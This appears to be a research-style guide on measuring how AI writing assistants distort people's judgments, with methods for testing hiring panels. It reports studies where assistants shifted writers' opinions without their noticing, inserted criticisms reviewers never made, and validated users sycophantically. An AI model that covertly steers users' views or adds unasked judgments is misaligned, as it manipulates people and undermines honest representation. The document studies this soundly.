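Here *x*ᵢ(0) is the opinion person *i* started with, *λ*ᵢ is how stubborn they are, and *W*ᵢⱼ is how much weight they give to person *j*. The function *f* is the AI's edit, which turns what *j* thinks into what *i* reads. In the simplest version, *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, so each edit pulls the opinion partway toward a fixed point *ν*.

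If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from one round of editing multiplied by (1 − *λ*)/(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)). Suppose each edit pulls opinions a tenth of the way toward *ν*, so that *m* = 0.9. The final shift is then about 4.7 times the one-round shift if people are very flexible (*λ* = 0.1), but about 0.9 times if they are stubborn (*λ* = 0.5), in which case the network doesn't amplify the shift.

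Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with 60% of them using AI and *f* estimated from Gemma's actual edits. The long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. It was largest when users were flexible and almost evenly divided, and the AI favored the smaller side. These results are simulated, and nobody measured whether real users changed their minds, although The Next Web reported them under the headline *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026).

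A candidate's file can go through several edits. An assistant might polish the interviewer's notes, then summarize them for a recruiter, then turn the summary into a memo for the panel. If every step pulls the text toward the same point, as in the simple version of the model, then *k* steps leave only *m*ᵏ of the writer's original distance from it. Three edits that each remove 10% of the remaining distance remove about 27% in total. Testing each edit separately would understate the drift, so the employer should also compare the final memo with the first notes.

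### When polishing adds content

An edit can also add judgments that nobody made. Some scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. To study such rules, Saha and colleagues had several models polish human reviews from 2017 or earlier. The models occasionally added new content when the prompt included the paper under review, didn't instruct them to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit above the draft's length. They tended to treat that limit as a target.

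In one example, the reviewer had written that the results "look good, but I'm not an expert in this area", and had asked a question about how the system was trained. The prompt for polishing the review did not tell the AI to preserve its content. In the excerpts that Saha and colleagues print, the polished version recommends rejection, asks for further experiments, calls one of the technical choices arbitrary, and omits the reviewer's admission about expertise. The researchers who submitted the paper would have received criticisms that the reviewer had not made.

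For the rest of their study, the researchers withheld the paper from the models, told them to preserve the review's content, and discarded any polished review more than 25% longer than the original. An employer could likewise keep the candidate's CV out of the prompt when a manager only wants her notes tidied.

Polishing can still change a reviewer's judgment without adding new content. One reviewer wrote that a paper's evaluation methods "require more work". After polishing under these stricter conditions, the review said that they "could be strengthened". The new wording weakens the criticism but adds no technical point, so strength needs its own score because the question that Gemini and the human raters answered would not catch the change.

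Explicit instructions seem to prevent invented content better than they prevent changes in stance and strength. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested were told to keep the writer's meaning but shifted it anyway. When Röttger and colleagues had an AI write from bullet points, it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the figure was 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's predicted stance cut the distortion to 3.4 points. But people then preferred the AI's version to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%, apparently in part because the selected versions also sounded less confident and less clear. A software company that aims for user satisfaction therefore has little reason to fix the problem.

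### What detectors can and can't tell

AI detectors estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text, not whether the text is faithful to what the person judged. Saha and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on their reviews. Pangram caught 98% of the reviews that an AI had written without a reviewer's input, and GPTZero caught 96%. They called almost none of the human reviews AI-generated.

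Reviews polished by AI were harder to classify. Pangram called 3.1% of them fully AI-generated and GPTZero 3.4%, even though the reviewers' content was intact. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer used AI only for polishing. Pangram labeled 75% of the polished reviews as human, but GPTZero labeled only 10.5% as human. Light corrections were safer. Pangram called none of 100 reviews AI-generated after all suggestions from Grammarly, a proofreading tool, were accepted.

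Added content makes a text look more artificial, but Pangram still gave the "AI" label to only around 20% of reviews that a model had accidentally expanded while polishing them. A detector may help find staff who let an AI write their assessments from scratch, but it can't show that a polished assessment is safe to use.

### Checking summaries

Summaries need a slightly different test because they have to leave things out. In the experiment on news interviews and product reviews, Alessa and colleagues found that summaries of interviews mostly moved between neutral and negative, in both directions. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. It affected 6% to 7% of reviews for three of the models and 21% for the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini.

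One customer called a tablet "fun" and "useful" and said they still enjoyed it most of the time, but were returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary kept the complaints and the return, but praised only the customization options and the choice of apps. The classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative. Each statement in the summary is fair, but a reader would get a worse impression of the tablet than the customer had.

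The researchers also tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions, and a fix for one often made another worse. For example, they told Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, not to omit any of the text or alter its sentiment. On product reviews, the share of summaries with a changed tone barely moved, from 14.5% to 15.2%, but the share that clearly favored the opening of the review over its middle rose from 7% to 23%. An employer that changes its prompt to fix one problem should therefore measure every kind of distortion again, including those that weren't a problem before.

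Before seeing the summary, someone who knows the case can mark the points in the source that could change the decision. In the interview notes, these would be the manager's doubt about her own verdict, the possible excuse for the candidate's vagueness, and her wish to see him again. Raters then check whether the summary includes each point and states it as strongly as the source does. This is more useful than counting every dropped claim, which would make any summary look bad.

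## Checking whether the writer's own opinion moved

Comparing texts can miss an edit that also changes the writer's mind. For example, the teacher who suspected that an essay's figures were out of date might read the polished comment, which states this as a fact, and come to believe it. If someone then asked her whether the comment says what she thinks, she would honestly say yes. If she had written the comment with an AI from the start, there would be no rough version to compare it with. An *opinion shift* is a change in the writer's own view caused by writing with an AI.

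A writer's approval doesn't rule out such a shift. In the British experiment on political paragraphs, writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. When Röttger and colleagues asked them why, they said in 52% of those cases that it reflected their opinion better. The AI may have found words they had been missing, or they may have moved toward its version as they read it. To tell which, you need to know what they thought before and after they saw the AI's text.

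### Experiments with biased assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues developed the basic experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, they got suggestions from a model with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved answers about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

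The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. Random assignment still let them compare the groups, but they couldn't measure how much any individual's opinion had changed. At the end, they asked participants what they had believed before the task. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So an employer can't reliably find out what a manager originally thought by asking her later.

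Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each that favored testing. Another group wrote alone, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing and on several unrelated issues, which helped hide the study's purpose.

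On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. This is equivalent to nearly half of them moving one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. But the suggestions kept appearing as people wrote, while the list came only at the start, so repetition may account for some of the difference.

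Roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse, so they weren't a random sample, but Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the refusers started out further from the AI's position than the average participant, and comparing them with people who wrote alone would understate their shift. An employer therefore can't measure influence just by counting the suggestions its staff accept.

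In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the missing baseline by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's, while those who wrote alone did not. Few people noticed this. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

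### How suggestions might change a writer's mind

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* offer an explanation. People usually begin writing by searching their memory for something to say. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions interrupted this search, so writers judged the AI's ideas before they had finished forming their own. After accepting a suggestion, they often made it their own by rewording it or adding personal experience. One participant accepted a general sentence in favor of social media and then felt they had to explain why they had said it. People tend to find arguments more persuasive when they have developed them themselves, so much of the change in opinion may come from elaborating on the suggestion.

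The study's writing logs fit this account. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing something about it in their own words. Part of this link may run the other way. The model was continuing the writer's text, so someone who had already mentioned bullying would probably get more suggestions about it. The logs come from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they help explain its result but don't independently confirm it.

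Nobody has established which psychological mechanism changes writers' opinions. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. The first two could also apply when an AI polishes someone's writing. Our manager approved the sentence "He is not yet ready for a leadership role", and may later take it as evidence of what she thought.

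### Why warnings don't help much

Telling writers about an influence they don't notice may not counter it. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions.

A generic warning also had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with 669 writers, some of whom saw a pop-up warning, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that version and their own.

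Warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might "validate you even when you are wrong" lowered their trust in it, but didn't significantly change how right they felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The margins of error allow for a small benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt. The participants were also asking for advice rather than writing with an assistant.

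One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The writer also can't tell from a general warning which sentence to distrust.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need help at the moment a suggestion appears. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. Participants used it to track how much they were reusing and to decide when to paraphrase, but a writer who paraphrases the AI's argument still adopts it. Gao (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, found that people relied less on an assistant when it was presented as having particular values. Relying less may not be enough to protect their opinions, since opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

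### Do the results apply to professional judgments?

Most of the evidence for opinion shifts comes from studies in which members of the public wrote once about a social or political issue, using an assistant that researchers had deliberately biased, and answered questions soon afterwards. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether it grows when people use the same assistant every day. Unlike those participants, our manager had already written down her view, and she had met the candidate, so she had her own evidence to weigh against the AI's wording.

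Ordinary assistants can also favor a side, though they differ widely. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six current models pick a side on 220 questions with no correct answer, then tested whether that choice affected their other replies. Every model argued for an assigned side at nearly full strength, whichever side it had picked. But the choice did affect how the models responded to a user who leaned one way. They criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned toward it. On public policy, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, three models mostly followed the user's, and the other two reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

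This suggests that asking "Is he ready to lead?" is riskier for a manager than asking for help expressing a view she already holds. But in the polishing experiments on social media posts, edits could still lean consistently to one side. Pradhan and colleagues tested no human users, and they cite earlier work in which ordinary, unsteered conversation had too small an effect on people's views to detect.

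The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer specialists answer simulated patient messages, first by themselves and later by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited replies were much more like the AI's drafts than like the replies the doctors had written alone. Agreement among the doctors' replies also rose, from an average kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. The AI's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but less often advised the patient to come in. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because the drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was.

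Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the AI's assessment instead of using it to phrase their own. But the study measured only what the doctors wrote, so their opinions may not have changed. A doctor might still have wanted to see a patient and failed to notice that the draft didn't say so. That oversight would also change the patient's care, but it needs a different remedy than a shift in opinion does. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* leaves the same question open for real hospital work, where clinicians used the AI's draft as a template for 58% of replies.

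A larger trial found no sign that AI text swayed specialists. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before some consultations, the specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a chatbot's report that summarized the patient's history and suggested diagnoses. The diagnoses, tests and treatments in their notes did not differ significantly from those for patients without a report. The comparison looked for systematic differences, so it could have missed changes that went in different directions for different patients. The specialists also examined the patients and wrote their own notes, so they were more like a manager who reads a summary before an interview than one who edits an AI's draft afterward.

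Neither medical study recorded the doctors' opinions both before and after they used the AI. So an employer, school or court that wants to know whether an assistant changes its people's judgments will probably have to run a test.

### A before-and-after test

The test needs a judgment recorded before anyone opens the AI, another one afterwards, and a group that writes alone. Suppose an employer shows its managers a recorded interview and has them all write rough notes. Half of them, chosen at random, polish the notes with the company's usual assistant, and the rest revise theirs by hand. Within each half, some managers rate the candidate's readiness from 0 to 100 both before and after revising, and others only afterwards. The average ratings might look like this:

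| Group | Before revising | After revising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, two ratings | 58 | 51 |
| Alone, two ratings | 58 | 56 |
| AI, one rating | | 48 |
| Alone, one rating | | 56 |

Among managers who gave two ratings, those with the AI became 7 points harsher. Those who revised alone became 2 points harsher, perhaps because they had more time to think, so the opinion shift is 5 points. Among managers who gave only one rating, the gap between those with and without the AI is 8 points. The 3-point difference suggests that recording a first judgment made people hold on to it, which is the effect that Jakesch and colleagues wanted to avoid. A test in which everyone gave a first rating would have understated the shift in normal use, when nobody writes down a number first.

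The managers should give the final rating with the text off the screen and among questions about other candidates, so that they don't just copy the verdict they have read. The employer should also use several interviews and look at more than the average shift in ratings, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. To detect these shifts, the employer can have blind raters score the verdict in each AI text, then check whether the manager's own rating moved toward it.

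An employer comparing only final ratings would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the one in the 2023 experiment. Adjusting for first ratings removes much of the ordinary disagreement between managers, so about 140 people per group would be enough if first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8. Few employers have that many interviewers, but each manager can rate many recorded interviews.

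When a separate group isn't practical, each person's own cases can provide a rougher comparison. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of cases where it agreed. The 0.3% is how often people changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI disagreeing. An employer could likewise compare how often a manager changes her first rating when the AI's draft disagrees with it and when it agrees.

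Asking the manager for another rating a few weeks later would show whether the shift lasts. This matters if the rejected candidate applies again and the panel asks her what she remembers of him.

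## Measuring the effect on outcomes

An edit can change a manager's notes, and even her opinion, without changing who gets the job. The AI's *counterfactual influence* is the difference between the decision the panel made with the AI's text and the one it would have made without it. Nobody can observe this for a single candidate, because a panel that has read the edited notes can't decide as if it hadn't. You can estimate it across many candidates, but the estimate depends on what you count.

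### Average shift and flip rate

The *average shift* is the change in the mean score or pass rate that the AI's text causes across many cases. If 30% of candidates pass on raw notes and 31% pass on edited ones, the average shift is 1 percentage point. The *flip rate* is the share of individual cases whose outcome changes, in either direction, because of the AI's text. The average shift can be near zero even when the flip rate is high, because the candidates who gain from the edits offset the ones who lose.

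*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how little can be learned from two pass rates. If a share *p*₀ of candidates pass on raw notes and *p*₁ pass on edited notes, the share who fail because of the edits is at least *p*₀ − *p*₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. With pass rates of 30% on raw notes and 31% on edited notes, the edits could cause anywhere from 0% to 30% of all candidates to fail. The share who pass because of the edits must be 1 point higher, so the flip rate, the share whose result changes either way, could be anywhere from 1% to 61%. Testing more candidates doesn't narrow this range.

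Knowing more about each candidate lowers the upper limit on how many could have failed because of the edits. Suppose an earlier skills test sorted 1,000 candidates into 200 strong ones, 600 weak ones and 200 in between. With either raw or edited notes, 95% of the strong candidates and 3% of the weak ones pass. In the middle group, 46% pass with raw notes and 51% with edited ones. At most 10 strong candidates, 18 weak ones and 92 in the middle could then have failed because of the edits. That is 12% of all candidates, compared with a limit of 30% without the test results.

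*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large trial at ICML, a machine learning conference. The conference randomly assigned some papers to a ban on AI use by reviewers and left others under a policy that allowed limited uses such as polishing. It accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. This is good evidence that the choice of policy had little effect on the overall acceptance rate. But each paper got its final decision under only one policy, so the two rates don't show how many papers would have had a different result under the other.

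### Weight of advice

When an AI proposes a number, you can measure how far a person moves toward it. *Weight of advice* is

(final − first) / (AI − first).

If a teacher first gives an essay 62, the AI says 70 and she settles on 68, she has moved 6 of the 8 points towards the AI's mark, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its mark. The measure comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor". For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the *switch fraction*, which is how often people drop their initial answer and take the AI's.

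The formula is undefined when the teacher and the AI start from the same mark, and it gives strange results when they start close together. If she first says 69, the AI says 70 and she ends on 72, the weight is 3. Researchers therefore often discard small gaps and cap the weights, which can change the conclusion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with advice from a company's AI or a personal one. One calculation, which gave more influence to rounds with large gaps, put the weights at 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one. Averaging person by person, after dropping gaps below five units and limiting each weight to between 0 and 1, gave 0.38 and 0.41, which put the personal AI slightly ahead. An employer or school should choose its formula before it sees the data.

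The teacher might also have raised the mark on a second reading without AI, so the measure needs a comparison group that reconsiders without it. A high weight also doesn't mean that she was wrong to change the mark. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, rates of agreement and switching don't show whether people followed the AI when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

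Polished comments usually contain no mark. Blind raters could estimate the mark each polished comment implies, and this estimate could serve as the AI's mark, but disagreements between raters would add error to the result.

### The human share of a decision

Some researchers have tried to express the human's part in a decision as a single percentage. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine produced:

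Responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output. *H* is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It equals 1 bit when passing and failing are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is certain. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average entropy left in *Z* after you see the machine's output.

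Suppose an AI recommends passing half the candidates, and the panel departs from its recommendations 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. Before you see the recommendation, a candidate is equally likely to pass or fail, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Once you see it, you can predict the outcome with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The human share is therefore 47%. If the panel departed from the AI only 1% of the time, the human share would be 8%.

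The calculation assumes that the process is stable, so that past frequencies describe future cases. It also assumes no random noise inside the system, so whatever the machine's output can't explain must come from the human. To predict the share from how accurate the human and the machine are, Douer and Meyer also assume that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is, has the same goals and has independent information.

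People sometimes keep more responsibility for a decision than they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory inspectors, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective while an automatic classifier also classified it. The predicted shares of responsibility were mostly close to the measured ones. But when the rectangles were hard to tell apart and the classifier was accurate, the students should have kept 12% of the responsibility and instead kept 46%. They would have done better by following the classifier every time, so a large human share of the responsibility does not guarantee a good decision.

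The measure also detects association rather than influence. A panel that had never seen the AI's recommendations but happened to agree with 90% of them would still score 47%, and one that ignored the files and tossed coins would score 100%.

The measure is also hard to apply to edited notes, because the machine in the model's worked example gathers its own information about the world, while an editing assistant gets its information from the manager. Suppose the assistant polishes her notes perfectly and the panel always follows them. Anyone who reads the polished notes can predict the decision, so the humans' share under the formula is zero, even though the manager's judgment decided every case. The measure may be useful for tools that make recommendations from their own data, but it can't show whether an editing assistant changed the outcome.

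### A trial with three panels

The most direct way to measure the assistant's effect on outcomes is to have different panels decide the same files from different versions of the notes. Suppose an employer takes 1,000 past files that still contain the interviewers' raw notes and has its usual assistant edit a copy of each set. Three panels then decide every file. The *raw panel* uses the raw notes, the *edited panel* uses the edited notes, and the *repeat panel* uses the raw notes again. No panel knows which version it has or what the others decided.

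Each of these should be many small panels, with the files distributed among them at random. Each panel should handle some raw notes and some edited ones, but never two versions of the same file. Otherwise, one panel's unusual strictness could look like an effect of the AI.

The raw and edited panels might decide like this:

| | Pass on edited notes | Fail on edited notes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
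| Pass on raw notes | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Fail on raw notes | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The pass rate rose by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so the employer can't tell the change from zero. Yet 190 of the 1,000 candidates (19%) got a different result, with 100 gaining a pass and 90 losing one.

Some of the 190 disagreements would have happened without the AI. The *noise baseline* is how often the same or equally qualified people would disagree about the same cases with no AI involved. In this trial, the raw and repeat panels differ on 120 files, or 12%. The *excess disagreement* is 19% minus 12%, or 7 points. If you treat the two comparisons as independent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.12 × 0.88)/1,000], which is about 3 points. Even the bottom of the range is about 4 points, so the edits changed something.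 The comparisons aren't independent, because both involve the raw panel and the same files, so the true margin is probably a little narrower. A statistician can estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole files.

Noise baselines can be high. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of its papers to two separate committees without telling the members. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If one committee had been using AI, someone without the baseline might have attributed all of the disagreement to the AI.

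An employer can't use a baseline measured elsewhere, because the rate of disagreement depends on the pass rate and on how many cases are close. If the two NeurIPS committees had accepted only the papers they chose for a talk or special mention, they would have disagreed on only 5.8% of papers, mostly because both would have rejected nearly everything. They would have chosen the same papers to accept hardly more often than by chance.

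The NeurIPS experiment also suggests a fair way to run such a trial on live cases. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. An employer could interview every candidate whom any panel approved, so that nobody lost an interview because of the experiment.

If the employer wants to know whether AI editing is worse than editing in general, it needs another panel to read notes polished by a human editor.

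### Why excess disagreement isn't a count of flips

It is tempting to conclude that the AI flipped 70 of the 1,000 decisions. To see why this doesn't follow, suppose a given file has a probability *p* of passing when a randomly chosen panel reads the raw notes, and *q* when one reads the edited notes. Two raw-note panels disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A raw-note panel and an edited-note panel disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the file's contribution to excess disagreement:

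(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

Three candidates show what this does.

| Candidate | Chance of passing on raw notes | Chance of passing on edited notes | Contribution to excess disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak on raw notes | 10% | 60% | +0.40 |
| Borderline | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Fairly strong | 70% | 90% | −0.08 |

The edit raises the borderline candidate's chance of passing from 50% to 100%, but it doesn't add to the excess disagreement. Panels already disagreed about this candidate half the time, and they still do when one of them reads the edited notes. For the fairly strong candidate, the edit makes panels agree more often, so it reduces the excess. A trial could therefore find no excess disagreement even though the edits had changed many outcomes, particularly in close cases.

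Still, a file's contribution to the excess can never be larger than the change in its chance of passing, so the excess is a minimum for the flip rate, apart from sampling error. A panel that is strict about a candidate's raw notes would probably also be strict about the edited ones. One panel judging both versions should therefore disagree with itself less often than two panels that each judge one version, which makes the two panels' disagreement rate a plausible maximum. In the example, the AI probably flipped between 7% and 19% of decisions.

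A fourth panel would help with the close cases. Suppose it decides from the same edited notes as the edited panel, and the two panels disagree on 100 files, or 10%. The employer then takes the disagreement rate between raw and edited notes and subtracts the average of the two rates for panels reading the same text: 19 − (12 + 10)/2 = 8 points. Algebraically, this equals the average of (*q* − *p*)². The square is never negative, so one candidate's change can't cancel another's, and the borderline candidate now counts. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, so the edits typically moved a candidate's chance of passing by about 28 points, though a few very large changes among many small ones could produce the same figure.

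### How many files a trial needs

The employer would need about 415 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point excess over a 12% baseline, again treating the comparisons as independent. Detecting a 3-point excess would take about 2,000 files. With 200 files, the margin of error on the 7-point result would be about 7 points, so the trial could easily miss a problem of that size.

Small average shifts are much harder to detect. Because the two panels differ on 19% of files, confirming a 1-percentage-point shift would take about 15,000 files if both panels decided every one. If each group had different candidates, it would take about 33,000 per group. Few employers decide that many cases, so most won't be able to tell a small average bias from none, even when they can show that individual results are changing.

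Using only close cases would make flips easier to find, but the resulting rate would apply only to those cases. The employer must weight it by how common close cases are before reporting a figure for everyone.

These numbers assume that every panel reads the version it is supposed to read. A trial that only permits or forbids AI is less sensitive, because people break the rules. Among ICML reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector labeled 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the detector is right, the permissive policy changed AI use in about 13 reviews out of 100, and the average would show roughly an eighth of any effect on those reviews. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so the effect on the reviews that changed could be as large as half a point. In a later survey by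 Kim and colleagues, reviewers reported a much bigger difference in AI use between the policies. If their reports are accurate, the largest possible effect is far smaller.

### What records can show

Employers, schools and courts that can't run a controlled trial still have records, such as logs from the AI assistant, dates and past decisions. They can most easily count how much of the AI's text people keep. But a manager who keeps every word may have checked it carefully or may not have read it.

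Measuring how much an AI changes a text also requires a comparison group, because people would have made some of the revisions anyway. At another conference, ICLR 2025, the organizers gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already submitted. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected for feedback, ignoring tiny changes such as typo corrections.

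The same trial shows why it is risky to measure an AI's effect only among the people who respond to it. Reviews that were revised after feedback grew by an average of 80 words, but being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by an average of only about 14. The reviewers who revised tended to have submitted early, and may have been more diligent to begin with. Thakkar and colleagues got the 14-word figure by comparing everyone selected, including those who ignored the feedback or never got any, with everyone not selected.

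Review time is mainly useful for identifying approvals given without a real review. Nobody can read a ten-page file in 20 seconds, so a reviewer who approves one that quickly hasn't properly reviewed it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

Re-deciding a sample of past cases comes closest to a trial. The employer draws files at random, removes the AI's text and the original decision, and gives the remaining evidence to people who haven't seen the case. Two of them should decide each file separately, to show how often people disagree even without the AI's text. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) also recommends using different people for the decisions with and without AI. It warns against asking experts what they would have done alone, since experts tend to overestimate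 their own accuracy and, after an AI error, may feel sure they would have avoided it.

If the right answer later becomes known, the comparison can also separate good changes from bad ones. In an invented example about cancer scans, Lehner and Yeo have an AI change 19.5% of doctors' diagnoses. It corrects 11.5% of all diagnoses and makes 8% wrong that had been right, while the share of patients told that they have cancer only falls from 32.5% to 32%. In hiring, though, nobody may ever learn how good a rejected candidate would have been.

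### Rollouts, outages and model updates

Sometimes an organization accidentally runs something like a trial. Suppose its northern office gets an AI assistant in March and its southern office gets one in September. Between February and April, the pass rate rises from 30% to 34% in the north and from 30% to 32% in the south. If the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the assistant raised the northern pass rate by 2 percentage points.

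Comparing outcomes before and after an AI assistant is introduced often fails to isolate its effect, because new software tends to come with new managers, forms or targets. Nielsen and colleagues note this problem in research on risk scores in criminal courts, which many places adopted alongside other reforms. An abrupt change is easier to study. Travis County, Texas, went from giving judges no risk assessments to providing them for 75% of defendants in January 2013, so researchers could compare cases from before and after.

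Overall rates can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Virginia, risk scores changed how judges treated defendants labeled low risk relative to those labeled high risk, but the total incarceration rate didn't fall. An employer should therefore group its cases by what the AI recommended, or by whether it made the notes harsher or milder, before looking for an effect. The employer should also repeat the analysis later, because Nielsen and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of risk scores faded as judges apparently returned to their old habits.

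During an outage, staff make decisions without the AI, so the employer can compare outcomes for candidates from those days with outcomes for candidates from the same weekdays before and after. The comparison is fair only if staff didn't hold difficult files until the assistant came back. Most outages are also too short to include many decisions.

An employer can use a model update to test whether panels' decisions depend on which model edits the notes. It can run the old and new models on the same saved notes, find the kinds of cases in which the new model is noticeably harsher, and check whether panels start rejecting more candidates of that kind after the update. This wouldn't show what panels would decide with no AI at all, because they have AI text both before and after the update.

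### Why 95% agreement can mean very little

Suppose the log shows that a panel agreed with the AI on 950 of 1,000 files, an override rate of 5%. The AI's effect on outcomes depends on what the panel would have decided alone, which the log doesn't show.

A log showing that people agreed with the AI on 950 of 1,000 files doesn't show how much its advice raised agreement. That depends on how often they would have matched the AI working alone. If they would have matched it on 900 files, the advice raised agreement by only 5 percentage points, but if they would have matched it on 600, the increase was 35 points.

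Even the smaller rise may matter. People who would have disagreed with the AI on 100 files now disagree on only 50, so they deferred to it in at least half of the cases where they would have decided differently. The high agreement on the other 900 files makes no difference to the candidates in those cases.

Some agreement happens by chance. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), two committees that each accepted 23.5% of papers at random would still agree on about 64% of all papers. A panel and an AI that both reject nearly every candidate will agree most of the time, even if they disagree about the few good ones.

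*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a risk tool used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool recommended whether to demand cash bail from people who had been arrested or release them on a signed promise to return to court. The researchers calculated its recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases. The percentages below are calculated from their published case counts.

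| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
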